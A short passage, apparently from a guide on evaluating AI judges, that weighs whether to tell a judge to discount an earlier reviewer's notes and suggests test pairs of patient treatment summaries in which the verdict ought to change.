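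Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how often the judge is right when it disagrees with the earlier reviewer. If it is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, it loses about 14 correct verdicts and gains 6 when it sees the notes without the instruction. With the instruction, it loses 4 and gains about 2, so the net loss falls from about 8 verdicts to 2. If the judge is right in only 40 of the 100, the notes produce a net gain of about 11 correct verdicts without the instruction but only 5 with it. At these rates, the instruction improves accuracy only if the judge is right in more than about 58% of disagreements.

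The same reasoning applies to emphasis, so a test of a judge should include some pairs in which the verdict ought to change. In one pair, two summaries of a patient's treatment plan could give the same facts in a different order. In another, the second summary could add that the patient cares for a disabled child and can't easily leave home. A judge that approves the plan in all four summaries has probably missed something important in the last summary.

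Some disagreements between versions will remain even after a careful check of the facts, because the decision depends on how to weigh pain relief against a monthly trip to hospital. In those cases, the judge should say that its verdict depends on this value judgment and leave it to the patient.
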